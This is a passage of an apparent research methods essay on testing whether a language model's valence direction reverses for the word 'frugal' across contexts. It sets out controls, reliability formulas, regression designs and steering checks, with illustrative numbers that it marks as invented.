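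In the first paper, the researchers wrote a short story for each category and had a language model paraphrase it 50 times. They averaged the last-token vectors for each category, which gave nine averages μ_1 to μ_9. With μ̄ as the mean of the nine, the axis is the direction v of length one that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ_k [(μ_k − μ̄) · v]²

This direction is the first principal component of the nine averages, and the researchers chose its sign so that joy scored positive. Like Hollowell's method, it finds valence only if valence is the main difference between the categories. In the second paper, the same procedure failed on recordings of brain activity. Joy and fear both scored strongly positive, and the direction seemed to track arousal instead.

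Rewording the stories made little difference. In the first paper, scores based on alternative sets of stories correlated at more than 0.93 on average. Changing the language made a much bigger difference. The English axis had a cosine of 0.47 with the Spanish axis and only 0.16 with the French one.

Removing the axis barely lowered the first paper's sentiment score (0.909 to 0.907), but the researchers retrained the classifier afterwards. In the second paper, removing it without retraining lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points in Llama 3 8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, which left Qwen3-8B's classifier at chance.

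A small example shows how retraining could make such a difference. Suppose a positive text has the vector (5, 2) and a negative one has (1, 1). A classifier adds the two entries and calls a text positive if the total exceeds 4.5. The totals are 7 and 2, so it gets both right. Removing the first entry changes the totals to 2 and 1, and the old classifier calls both texts negative. A retrained classifier lowers its threshold to 1.5 and gets both right again, because the second entry also carries information about sentiment.

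Retraining is probably not the whole explanation. The papers used different models, and the second removed the axis at every layer and every token, which is more drastic than removing it from one layer's vectors.

If several directions separate the training examples equally well, we can't use accuracy on those examples to choose one for "frugal". In the example, both entries separate the two texts perfectly, with a midpoint of 3 on the first and 1.5 on the second. If the vector at "frugal" in the host's passage is (4, 1), the word scores 1 above the midpoint on the first entry and 0.5 below it on the second. Two researchers with equally accurate classifiers could therefore disagree about whether the valence of "frugal" had flipped.

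### Did the word change, or the direction?

A reversed score may mean that the model represents "frugal" differently in the new passage. It may also mean that the direction no longer measures valence there. The scores for "frugal" alone cannot separate these possibilities, but scores for words of stable valence can help. Suppose a researcher replaces "frugal" with "kind" and then with "cruel" in the same passages. The first row below gives invented scores for the treasurer, and the others give four possible results for the host:

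| Passage | "Kind" | "Frugal" | "Cruel" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | 3 | 1.5 | −3 | |
| Host | 3 | −1.5 | −3 | "Frugal" changed |
| Host | 0 | −1.5 | −6 | Every score fell by 3 |
| Host | −3 | −1.5 | 3 | The direction reversed |
| Host | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1.6 | The direction stopped separating the words |

"Frugal" has the same score in all four host rows. To compare it with the stable words, we can rescale the scores within each passage so that "cruel" is at −1 and "kind" is at 1:

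s′ = 2 × (s − s_cruel) / (s_kind − s_cruel) − 1

"Frugal" then scores 0.5 for the treasurer. For the host it scores −0.5 in the first case but still 0.5 in the next two, so only the first is evidence that the word's valence changed. In the last case the formula divides by 0.2, so a small error could change the score a lot. A researcher should check the gap between the stable words before rescaling, and use several words at each end.

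This comparison assumes that words keep their positions relative to one another even when context shifts them all. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) offers some support, finding that a concept's representation changes with context while its relations to other concepts stay consistent.

By this standard, the direction fails on opposite day, because even questions about basic facts reversed. It passes in the two conversations, because general questions kept a positive margin while questions about the topic reversed. But passing doesn't show that the direction tracks what is true rather than what the character would say, because both give the same answer to a general question such as whether sound travels in a vacuum. "Kind" and "cruel" have the same weakness. "Kind" is pleasant and used to praise, and "cruel" is unpleasant and used to blame, so the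 pair can't show whether a direction tracks pleasantness or praise.

The stable words should therefore include some that are related to the topic. "Trustworthy" and "dishonest" are also relevant to handling money, and they should keep their valence whether Tweedy is a treasurer or a host. "Generous" would be a bad choice, since a treasurer who is generous with the college's funds may be bad at the job. The stable words should not include any used to learn the direction, and human raters should confirm that their valence is the same in both passages.

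#### Learning the direction again from other examples

To tell whether context changes a direction, a researcher needs to know how much the direction changes when only the examples differ. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured this with 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages about 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer. They then repeatedly split the other fifteen into two groups, learned a direction from each group and took the cosine between the two directions.

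Split-half agreement, the average cosine between directions, was 0.737 to 0.870 for English across four models using the last token, but only 0.101 to 0.399 for Yoruba. Classifiers could still predict sentiment in Yoruba better than chance. In one model, the classifier was right 62.5% of the time although split-half agreement was 0.101, so measuring a classifier's accuracy can't replace this check.

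Each direction came from only about 30 pairs, and larger samples should give steadier results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared directions from smaller samples with one from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are probably a little high, because the smaller samples seem to have come from the same 500 pairs.

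Some evaluative directions may need more data than others. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) resampled its training data 200 times to test the stability of directions for several kinds of moral concern. The direction for care and harm, the one closest to "cruel", was the least stable. It met the paper's standard, an average cosine above 0.8, in only 10 of 16 layers.

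High agreement can also be misleading. In one of the models that Said and colleagues tested, directions for Yoruba agreed at 0.943 in an early layer. But the sentiment direction there had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones, so the method had reliably found length. Matching the positive and negative training sentences for length removes this particular risk.

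#### Learning a direction within each context

The most direct check is to learn one valence direction from stable words in treasurer passages and another from stable words in host passages. If "frugal" is still negative for the host on the host direction, with the zero point also set from host passages, a change in the direction is a much less likely explanation for the flip.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) made a similar comparison for truth in *How Context Shapes Truth*. For each statement, they took the difference between a model's vectors when it was about to give a true response and a false one, both with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In four models, the two differences were nearly at right angles in the early layers. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers but never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed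 the direction of the difference more than passages that agreed with it.

Those angles are probably larger than the actual turn in a shared truth direction, because each came from a single true–false pair, and single pairs vary a lot. Adarsh and colleagues also found that adding context generally made the true–false difference vectors longer. The same shift in score may therefore mean less in one passage than in another, which is another reason to rescale with stable words.

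Two directions learned from limited data will never match exactly, even if context has no effect. Said and colleagues give a formula for the cosine to expect from sampling error alone. With r_T and r_H as the split-half agreement in the treasurer and host passages, it is:

expected cosine = √(g(r_T) × g(r_H)), where g(r) = 2r / (1 + r)

This is the same kind of ceiling as for human ratings, and g is the earlier formula for averaging n ratings, with n = 2 because each half contains only half the examples. If r_T = 0.80 and r_H = 0.74, then g gives 0.89 and 0.85, and the expected cosine is about 0.87. An observed cosine of 0.50 would suggest that the direction had turned, but 0.85 would not.

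The treasurer and host directions should come from different stable words. If "kind" appears in both training sets, anything peculiar to that word will make the two directions look more alike. Said and colleagues had a similar problem when they translated sentences into English and back. In all fifteen comparisons, the directions from the back-translated texts matched those from the originals better than the formula predicted, presumably because the texts shared so much content.

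If "frugal" flips valence on the original direction but not on the one relearned in the host, the flip should not count as established. If the relearned direction has low split-half agreement, the researcher needs a larger set of stable words before drawing any conclusion.

#### Comparing with random directions

A shift along the valence direction is interesting only if it is larger than the shift along directions that have nothing to do with valence. Suppose the vector at "frugal" moves by Δh between the two passages, and each vector has d entries. Along random directions of length one, the shifts average zero and have a standard deviation of:

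|Δh| / √d

With 4,096 entries and a change of length 64, the standard deviation is 64/√4,096 = 1, so a shift of −4 along the valence direction would be four standard deviations from zero.

Comparing the learned direction with random ones is a fairly easy test to pass, because models' vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, and a direction learned from real words is likely to follow some of that variation. A harder test keeps the same training words but shuffles their positive and negative labels before learning the direction. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* used both controls to test whether certain directions contained information about tone and audience. Removing those directions left 46% to 64% of the measured structure, while removing random directions left all of it and removing directions learned from shuffled labels left 97% to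 99%.

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* shows why it is worth comparing a valence direction with random directions. Across 36 classifiers trained to recognise emotions from brain recordings, those that encoded the valence axis more strongly tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.885. A standard significance test gave a p-value below one in a trillion, yet about one in fifteen random directions produced a correlation at least as high. *Nine Emotion Centroids* used only three random directions for each model, which is too few to reveal this problem. Once a researcher has saved the vectors, scoring them along a thousand random directions takes almost no extra time.

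## A complete test of one word, with numbers

No published study appears to have run the whole test on a thick term, so the scores and ratings for "frugal" here are invented. A few studies have tested something similar to parts of it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) scored words with two meanings on features for particular concepts. In four models, 69% to 83% of these words scored higher in the context that matched the concept. But those words changed meaning between contexts, whereas "frugal" describes the same habit in every context. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) used BERT's vectors to look for words, such as "terrific", that gained or lost positive meaning over time, but it compared historical periods rather than individual sentences.

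Venkatesh ran a flip test on whole prompts. To pass, good and bad versions of the same news had to shift a model's next-word score in the expected, opposite directions from a neutral version. In three models, 69%, 80% and 85% of the prompts passed. Venkatesh takes 50% as the chance level, but two random, independent signs would pass only a quarter of the time, and a model that reacted only to the topic would hardly ever pass. A better baseline for a test of "frugal" is how often other words flip in the same passages.

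### Passages in which tone and evaluation disagree

"Thankfully our frugal host has retired" is good news that contains a criticism. A score that only followed the tone of the sentence should be positive at "frugal", so sentences like this are useful. This one suits an encoder but not a decoder, which reaches "frugal" before "host". These four passages keep the idea and put everything relevant before the word:

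| | Treasurer | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | "Our treasurer spends little on college dinners. Luckily, he is staying. He is frugal." | "Our host spends little on college dinners. Unluckily, he is staying. He is frugal." |
| Leaving | "Our treasurer spends little on college dinners. Sadly, he is leaving. He is frugal." | "Our host spends little on college dinners. Thankfully, he is leaving. He is frugal." |

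The speaker likes the treasurer and dislikes the host in both the staying and the leaving passages. The treasurer's passage has the happier tone when the two stay, but the host's does when they leave. A score that followed only tone would therefore be higher for the treasurer in the staying passages and for the host in the leaving ones.

A researcher might write 24 such sets with different people and wording, and keep only those in which raters hear the intended praise or criticism. The researcher has to select the sets before anyone looks at the model's scores, because otherwise they could keep the sets that happen to produce a flip. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) followed this order in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, where they tested whether models judge moral questions with separate components. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories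 rated 242 pairs of phrases. The researchers kept 227 pairs under a rule they had fixed in advance, and read no model results until the list was final.

### A neutral adjective in the same place

The next step is to put a neutral adjective, such as "bearded", where "frugal" was and score it in the same passages. Suppose these are the averages at a layer chosen with other words:

| Passage | "Frugal" | "Bearded" | Difference |
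|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer, staying | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Host, staying | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Treasurer, leaving | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Host, leaving | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the staying passages, the raw score at "frugal" falls from 1.1 for the treasurer to −0.2 for the host. The score at the control word, "bearded", also changes sign, from 0.5 to −0.5, although a beard is neither a virtue in a treasurer nor a fault in a host. Most of the fall of 1.3 at "frugal" therefore probably comes from the context. Subtracting the control scores leaves 0.6 and 0.3, so the corrected score falls by 0.3 but stays positive.

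In the leaving passages, the raw score at "frugal" rises by 0.7, but the difference again falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A researcher with only the raw scores could have concluded from this pair that "frugal" becomes more positive for the host, and from the other pair that it turns negative.

The subtraction works because it removes β, the context's contribution to any word's score. With f for "frugal", k for the control and c for the context:

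s(f, c) − s(k, c) = (α_f − α_k) + (γ_fc − γ_kc)

The words' usual valences, α, don't change between passages, so if the control has no adjustment of its own, any change in the difference must come from γ, the adjustment specific to "frugal".

Subtraction also replaces the original zero point with the control's score. A control that scored 0.4 higher in both staying passages, perhaps "athletic", would leave 0.2 and −0.1 for "frugal", which looks like a flip even though the shift is −0.3 with either control. Averaging several controls that raters place at neutral is therefore safer.

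The result also needs a margin of error. If the host's difference of 0.3 varied across the 24 sets with a standard deviation of 0.6, its standard error would be 0.6/√24 ≈ 0.12. The 95% interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.55, so "frugal" would still score above the control. (This interval does not include any error in the choice of control.)

A control scored in a different, neutral sentence would not be adequate. Liga and colleagues measured how much a model's answer changed when they copied the output of one attention head, a component of the attention mechanism, between two versions of a prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average effect for moral phrases was 2.25 times as large as for control phrases with different endings and answer words, but 1.03 times as large as for non-moral judgments with the same endings and answer words. The two sets of controls also differed in content, so this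 comparison can't show which difference changed the ratio.

Swapping the last word of the prompts showed that some learned features that had seemed to detect moral content were responding mostly to the word "morally". Their average activation on moral prompts was 0.150 when the prompts ended in "morally", but fell to 0.007 when the same prompts ended in "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" replaced the last word.

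Researchers who study historical changes in meaning have had a similar problem. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, found that methods based on contextual embeddings often report large changes for words that have kept their dictionary meaning, because the contexts in which those words appear have changed.

### When context does not add equally

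Subtracting the control assumes that the context adds the same amount to both words' scores. But the amounts may differ, because the model can give the earlier tokens different attention weights at each adjective.

The invented scores also fit a different explanation. Suppose that moving from the treasurer's staying passage to the host's halves every word's score and then lowers it by 0.75:

"frugal": 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.75 = −0.2

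"bearded": 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.5

The scores are the same as before, but "frugal" now has no adjustment of its own. The remaining shift of −0.3 appears only because the context halved the gap between the two words. The leaving passages can't rule this out, since the gap halves there too.

Words with a stable valence can help distinguish equal addition from halving. If "kind" scores 3 and "cruel" scores −3 in the treasurer passage, equal addition predicts 2 and −4 in the host passage, while halving predicts 0.75 and −2.25. If the host scores fit halving better, the researcher should rescale "frugal" in each passage, with "cruel" at −1 and "kind" at 1, instead of subtracting. "Frugal" then scores about 0.37 in both passages, so even the shift disappears.

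People don't simply add up the valences of a noun and an adjective either. In *The emotion potential of simple sentences* (Lüdtke and Jacobs, 2015), participants rated short sentences such as "The grandpa is lonely", and negative adjectives had an especially strong influence on the ratings. That result is about people and whole sentences, but a model trained on human writing might combine words in a similarly uneven way.

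The subtraction also fails if the control takes on a valence from its context. A reader of "Thankfully, he is leaving. He is bearded" might wonder whether the speaker dislikes the beard. In *Learning new words via reading*, people read stories containing invented adjectives and then suggested meanings for them. The suggested meanings had average valence ratings of 4.89 after negative stories, 5.62 after neutral ones and 5.98 after positive ones. A familiar word like "bearded" should shift less, and the remark about dinners gives readers another explanation for the speaker's attitude. Still, raters should judge the control in every passage too.

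If "bearded" did become a criticism of the host, subtracting its score would remove too much. Suppose 0.4 of the 1.0 drop in its score came from this change. Without that 0.4, the control would have scored −0.1 for the host, and the corrected score for "frugal" would be −0.2 − (−0.1) = −0.1. The shift would then be −0.7, and "frugal" would have flipped after all.

### Words that split into several tokens

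*From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that when a model splits a word into several tokens, a representation of the whole word emerges at the last one. If the model splits "frugal", the last token is therefore the one to score.

A model takes a few layers to combine the pieces of a word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this process in Llama2-7B and found that attention carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one, where the small network that follows attention combines them. They found the same two stages in twelve models. The process took 1 to 5 layers in models that mark position by rotating vectors inside the attention mechanism, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Until the pieces are combined, the score may reflect a fragment such as "ugal" more than the whole word.

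Busigin and Pinter also built a probe that uses early layers to predict whether a model has joined the pieces successfully. It scored 0.94 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe like this could show whether a model handles "frugal" as one word. The control should split into the same number of pieces as "frugal", so a researcher may need to replace "bearded" with another neutral adjective for some models.

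### Whether the scores predict the ratings

Suppose the average human ratings of "frugal", on the scale from −3 to 3, are 1.5 for the treasurer and −1.4 for the host. People hear the word's valence reverse, while the model's corrected score also falls but stays positive.

To find out whether scores follow ratings more generally, a researcher needs many words with their own passages, such as "blunt" for an editor and a receptionist. The question is whether a word's score predicts its rating better than the tone of the passage alone does. This regression answers it:

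y_ij = b_0 + b_1 D_j + b_2 T_j + (u_w + v_w D_j) + p_j + (q_i + z_i D_j) + e_ij

- y_ij is the rating that person i gives to the word in passage j.
- D_j is the word's score in that passage after subtracting the control, minus the same word's average across its passages.
- T_j is the sentiment of the passage with the word blanked out, as other people rate it, again minus the average for that word's passages.
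- u_w, p_j and q_i are random intercepts. They allow some words, passages and raters to have higher ratings overall.
- v_w and z_i are random slopes. They allow the link between score and rating to be stronger for some words and some raters.
- e_ij is whatever remains unexplained.

If b_1 is positive, a word's rating tends to rise with its score, even among passages with the same tone. Measuring D from each word's own average compares each word only with itself. The staying and leaving passages help separate the effects of D and T.

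A researcher who doubts that context adds equally to the word's score and the control's score can enter them as separate predictors in a regression. The regression then estimates how much of the control's score to remove.

Even a clearly positive b_1 does not establish a flip. With b_1 = 0.8, a shift of −0.3 in the score for "frugal" predicts that its rating will fall by only 0.24, but the raters' average fell by 2.9.

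Including random slopes for raters can change the result. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people label hateful text, used random intercepts for annotators because some are more sensitive than others, but it left out random slopes. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) had three annotators score the output of eight systems on tests of emotional text. Averaging over the annotators gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ for the difference between systems, but treating them as a sample of possible annotators gave 0.76, because they disagreed about the systems more than the systems differed. Three raters are too few to generalize from, so a test of "frugal" should recruit many more.

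### A hundred sentences about one word

A hundred pairs of passages about "frugal" would show quite precisely how "frugal" behaves but very little about thick terms in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment in which two researchers compare nouns with verbs, each using different words. They get opposite results, both statistically significant, because each result holds only for the words selected. Generalizing from those words to all nouns and verbs is a mistake that the psychologist Herbert Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973.

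The size of the problem depends on how much words differ. Let W be the number of thick terms and M the number of pairs of passages for each. If the words' true shifts have a variance of τ², and pairs for the same word vary around its true shift with a variance of σ², then:

variance of the average shift = τ²/W + σ²/(W × M)

With τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, we get:

| Words | Pairs per word | Standard error |
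|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.12 |

Adding 900 more pairs about "frugal" barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 100 pairs over 20 words reduces it by more than two thirds. A researcher who treated the 100 pairs about "frugal" as independent evidence about thick terms would calculate a standard error of 0.10. An average shift of −0.3 would then appear to be three standard errors from zero, when it is actually about 0.6 standard errors away. With only one word, the researcher also can't estimate τ.

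Testing whether thick terms shift more than other words requires a comparison group, such as the descriptive words of similar valence in *Thickness is more than affective valence*. It also requires a random slope that lets each word respond differently to the change of context. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated designs of this form, with 24 units in two groups and each unit measured under two conditions. The units could be people or words. These are the rates of false positives, which should be about 5%:

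| Measurements per unit in each condition | Without the random slope | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.0% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 26.7% | 6.4% |
| 16 | 39.5% | 6.3% |

Without the slope, using more sentences per word makes false positives more common, because the estimated uncertainty shrinks even when a difference is specific to the selected words.

### Changing the word's vector

A score shows what a researcher can read from a vector, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, the researcher can change the vector at "frugal" and ask the model about the passage afterwards. One way is to give the host's vector the treasurer's score and leave the rest of it alone:

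h′ = h + (s_T − s_H) v/|v|

For the staying passages, this adds 1.1 − (−0.2) = 1.3 along the valence direction. Tigges and colleagues made this kind of swap in Pythia-1.4B. With a direction learned as a difference of averages, the swap produced 73.9% of the full change in the model's answers for simple made-up film reviews and 27.5% for real ones. With a random direction, it produced 0.4% and 0.1%.

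The researcher then asks, "Is the speaker's last remark praise or criticism?" The question should not repeat "frugal", because the second occurrence would have an unedited vector. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by editing both occurrences. They asked models whether they associated a word such as "piano" more with "beautiful" or with "ugly", and added a direction only at the tokens of that word. This changed the answers even though the models produced them from a token that was not edited. Each added vector was a third as long as the word's own vector. The effects were about ten times weaker in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in a 3-billion one, so a weak effect in a large model may just mean that the model is hard to steer.

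Edits along one scale also changed answers on related scales. Moving "piano" towards "beautiful" could make a model more likely to call it soft. For a thick term, the researcher should therefore also ask a descriptive question, such as whether the host spends little. The passage would have to omit the remark about dinners, because that remark reveals the answer. If the edit turns criticism into praise but the model still answers that the host spends little, the edit has changed the evaluation and kept the description. If the model now answers that he spends freely, the edit may have turned "frugal" into something like "generous".

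An edit at earlier tokens can affect a later answer even when the text stays the same. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write descriptions of two meaningless "zones". They then ran the same text through the model again, adding a valence direction only at one zone's tokens, and stopped adding it before the model chose between the zones. In five of seven models, the choice clearly followed the added valence. These edits covered whole passages, so an edit at one word may have a much smaller effect.

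Some of their checks would also suit "frugal". They compared the valence direction with random directions of the same length and with unrelated ones, such as indoor to outdoor. Some unrelated directions shifted the model's choice the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted them, so if an effect really comes from valence, subtracting the direction should have the opposite effect to adding it. They also asked the model which zone it would avoid, in case it was biased towards one answer.

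Suppose the log odds of "praise" over "criticism" are 1.4 for the treasurer and −1.0 for the host. Adding 1.3 along the valence direction raises the host's figure to −0.4, and subtracting 1.3 lowers it to −1.6. Edits along random directions leave it between −1.1 and −0.9. The addition closes 0.6/2.4, or 25%, of the gap between the two passages. That would be good evidence that the model uses the valence direction at this token.

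A change in the answer after the edit at "frugal" would not show that the model was using the valence of "frugal" in particular, because most of the 1.3 came from the context. The researcher should make the same edit at "bearded" and measure the change in the answer. If the answer changes as much as it did for "frugal", the model probably treats the edit as a change in the general tone.

A missing effect is harder to interpret. The model can still use the vectors at "host" and "Unluckily", so it may call the remark a criticism even after the researcher changes the vector at "frugal". The format of the question can matter too. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two things caused the other. A probe could read the right answer from the models' vectors at least 94% of the time, and the models were nearly always right when they chose between options A and B, but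 they often gave wrong yes-or-no answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding an average direction corrected only 8 of 42 wrong answers. A researcher should ask about "frugal" in more than one format before concluding that the model does not use the information in that word's vector.

### What each pattern of results supports

The researcher should decide how to interpret each outcome before running the model. "No shift" should mean that the whole interval falls within a small preset margin, such as −0.2 to 0.2. A non-significant result alone does not show this. Liga and colleagues set such a margin for their ratios, treating values between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful difference.

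| Raw score at "frugal" | After subtracting the control | Other evidence | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Flips | Ratings reverse, and editing the vector changes the answer | The model represents "frugal" with opposite valences in these passages and uses them |
| Flips | Shifts but keeps its sign | Ratings reverse | The context caused most of the change; the rest may be specific to "frugal" if context adds equally |
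| Flips | No shift | Ratings do not reverse | The flip came from surrounding sentiment |
| Keeps its sign | Flips | Ratings reverse | The tone of the passages hid a reversal |
| Flips or keeps its sign | No shift | Ratings reverse | The model misses the reversal, or represents it at other tokens or along other directions |
| Flips or keeps its sign | Flips | Ratings do not reverse | The valence direction or the control is probably faulty |
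| Flips or keeps its sign | Flips | Ratings reverse, but editing the vector has no effect | The reversal is readable at "frugal", but the model's answer may depend on other tokens |
| Flips or keeps its sign | Flips | Ratings reverse for other thick terms too, but their scores do not | The result holds for "frugal" but not for thick terms in general |
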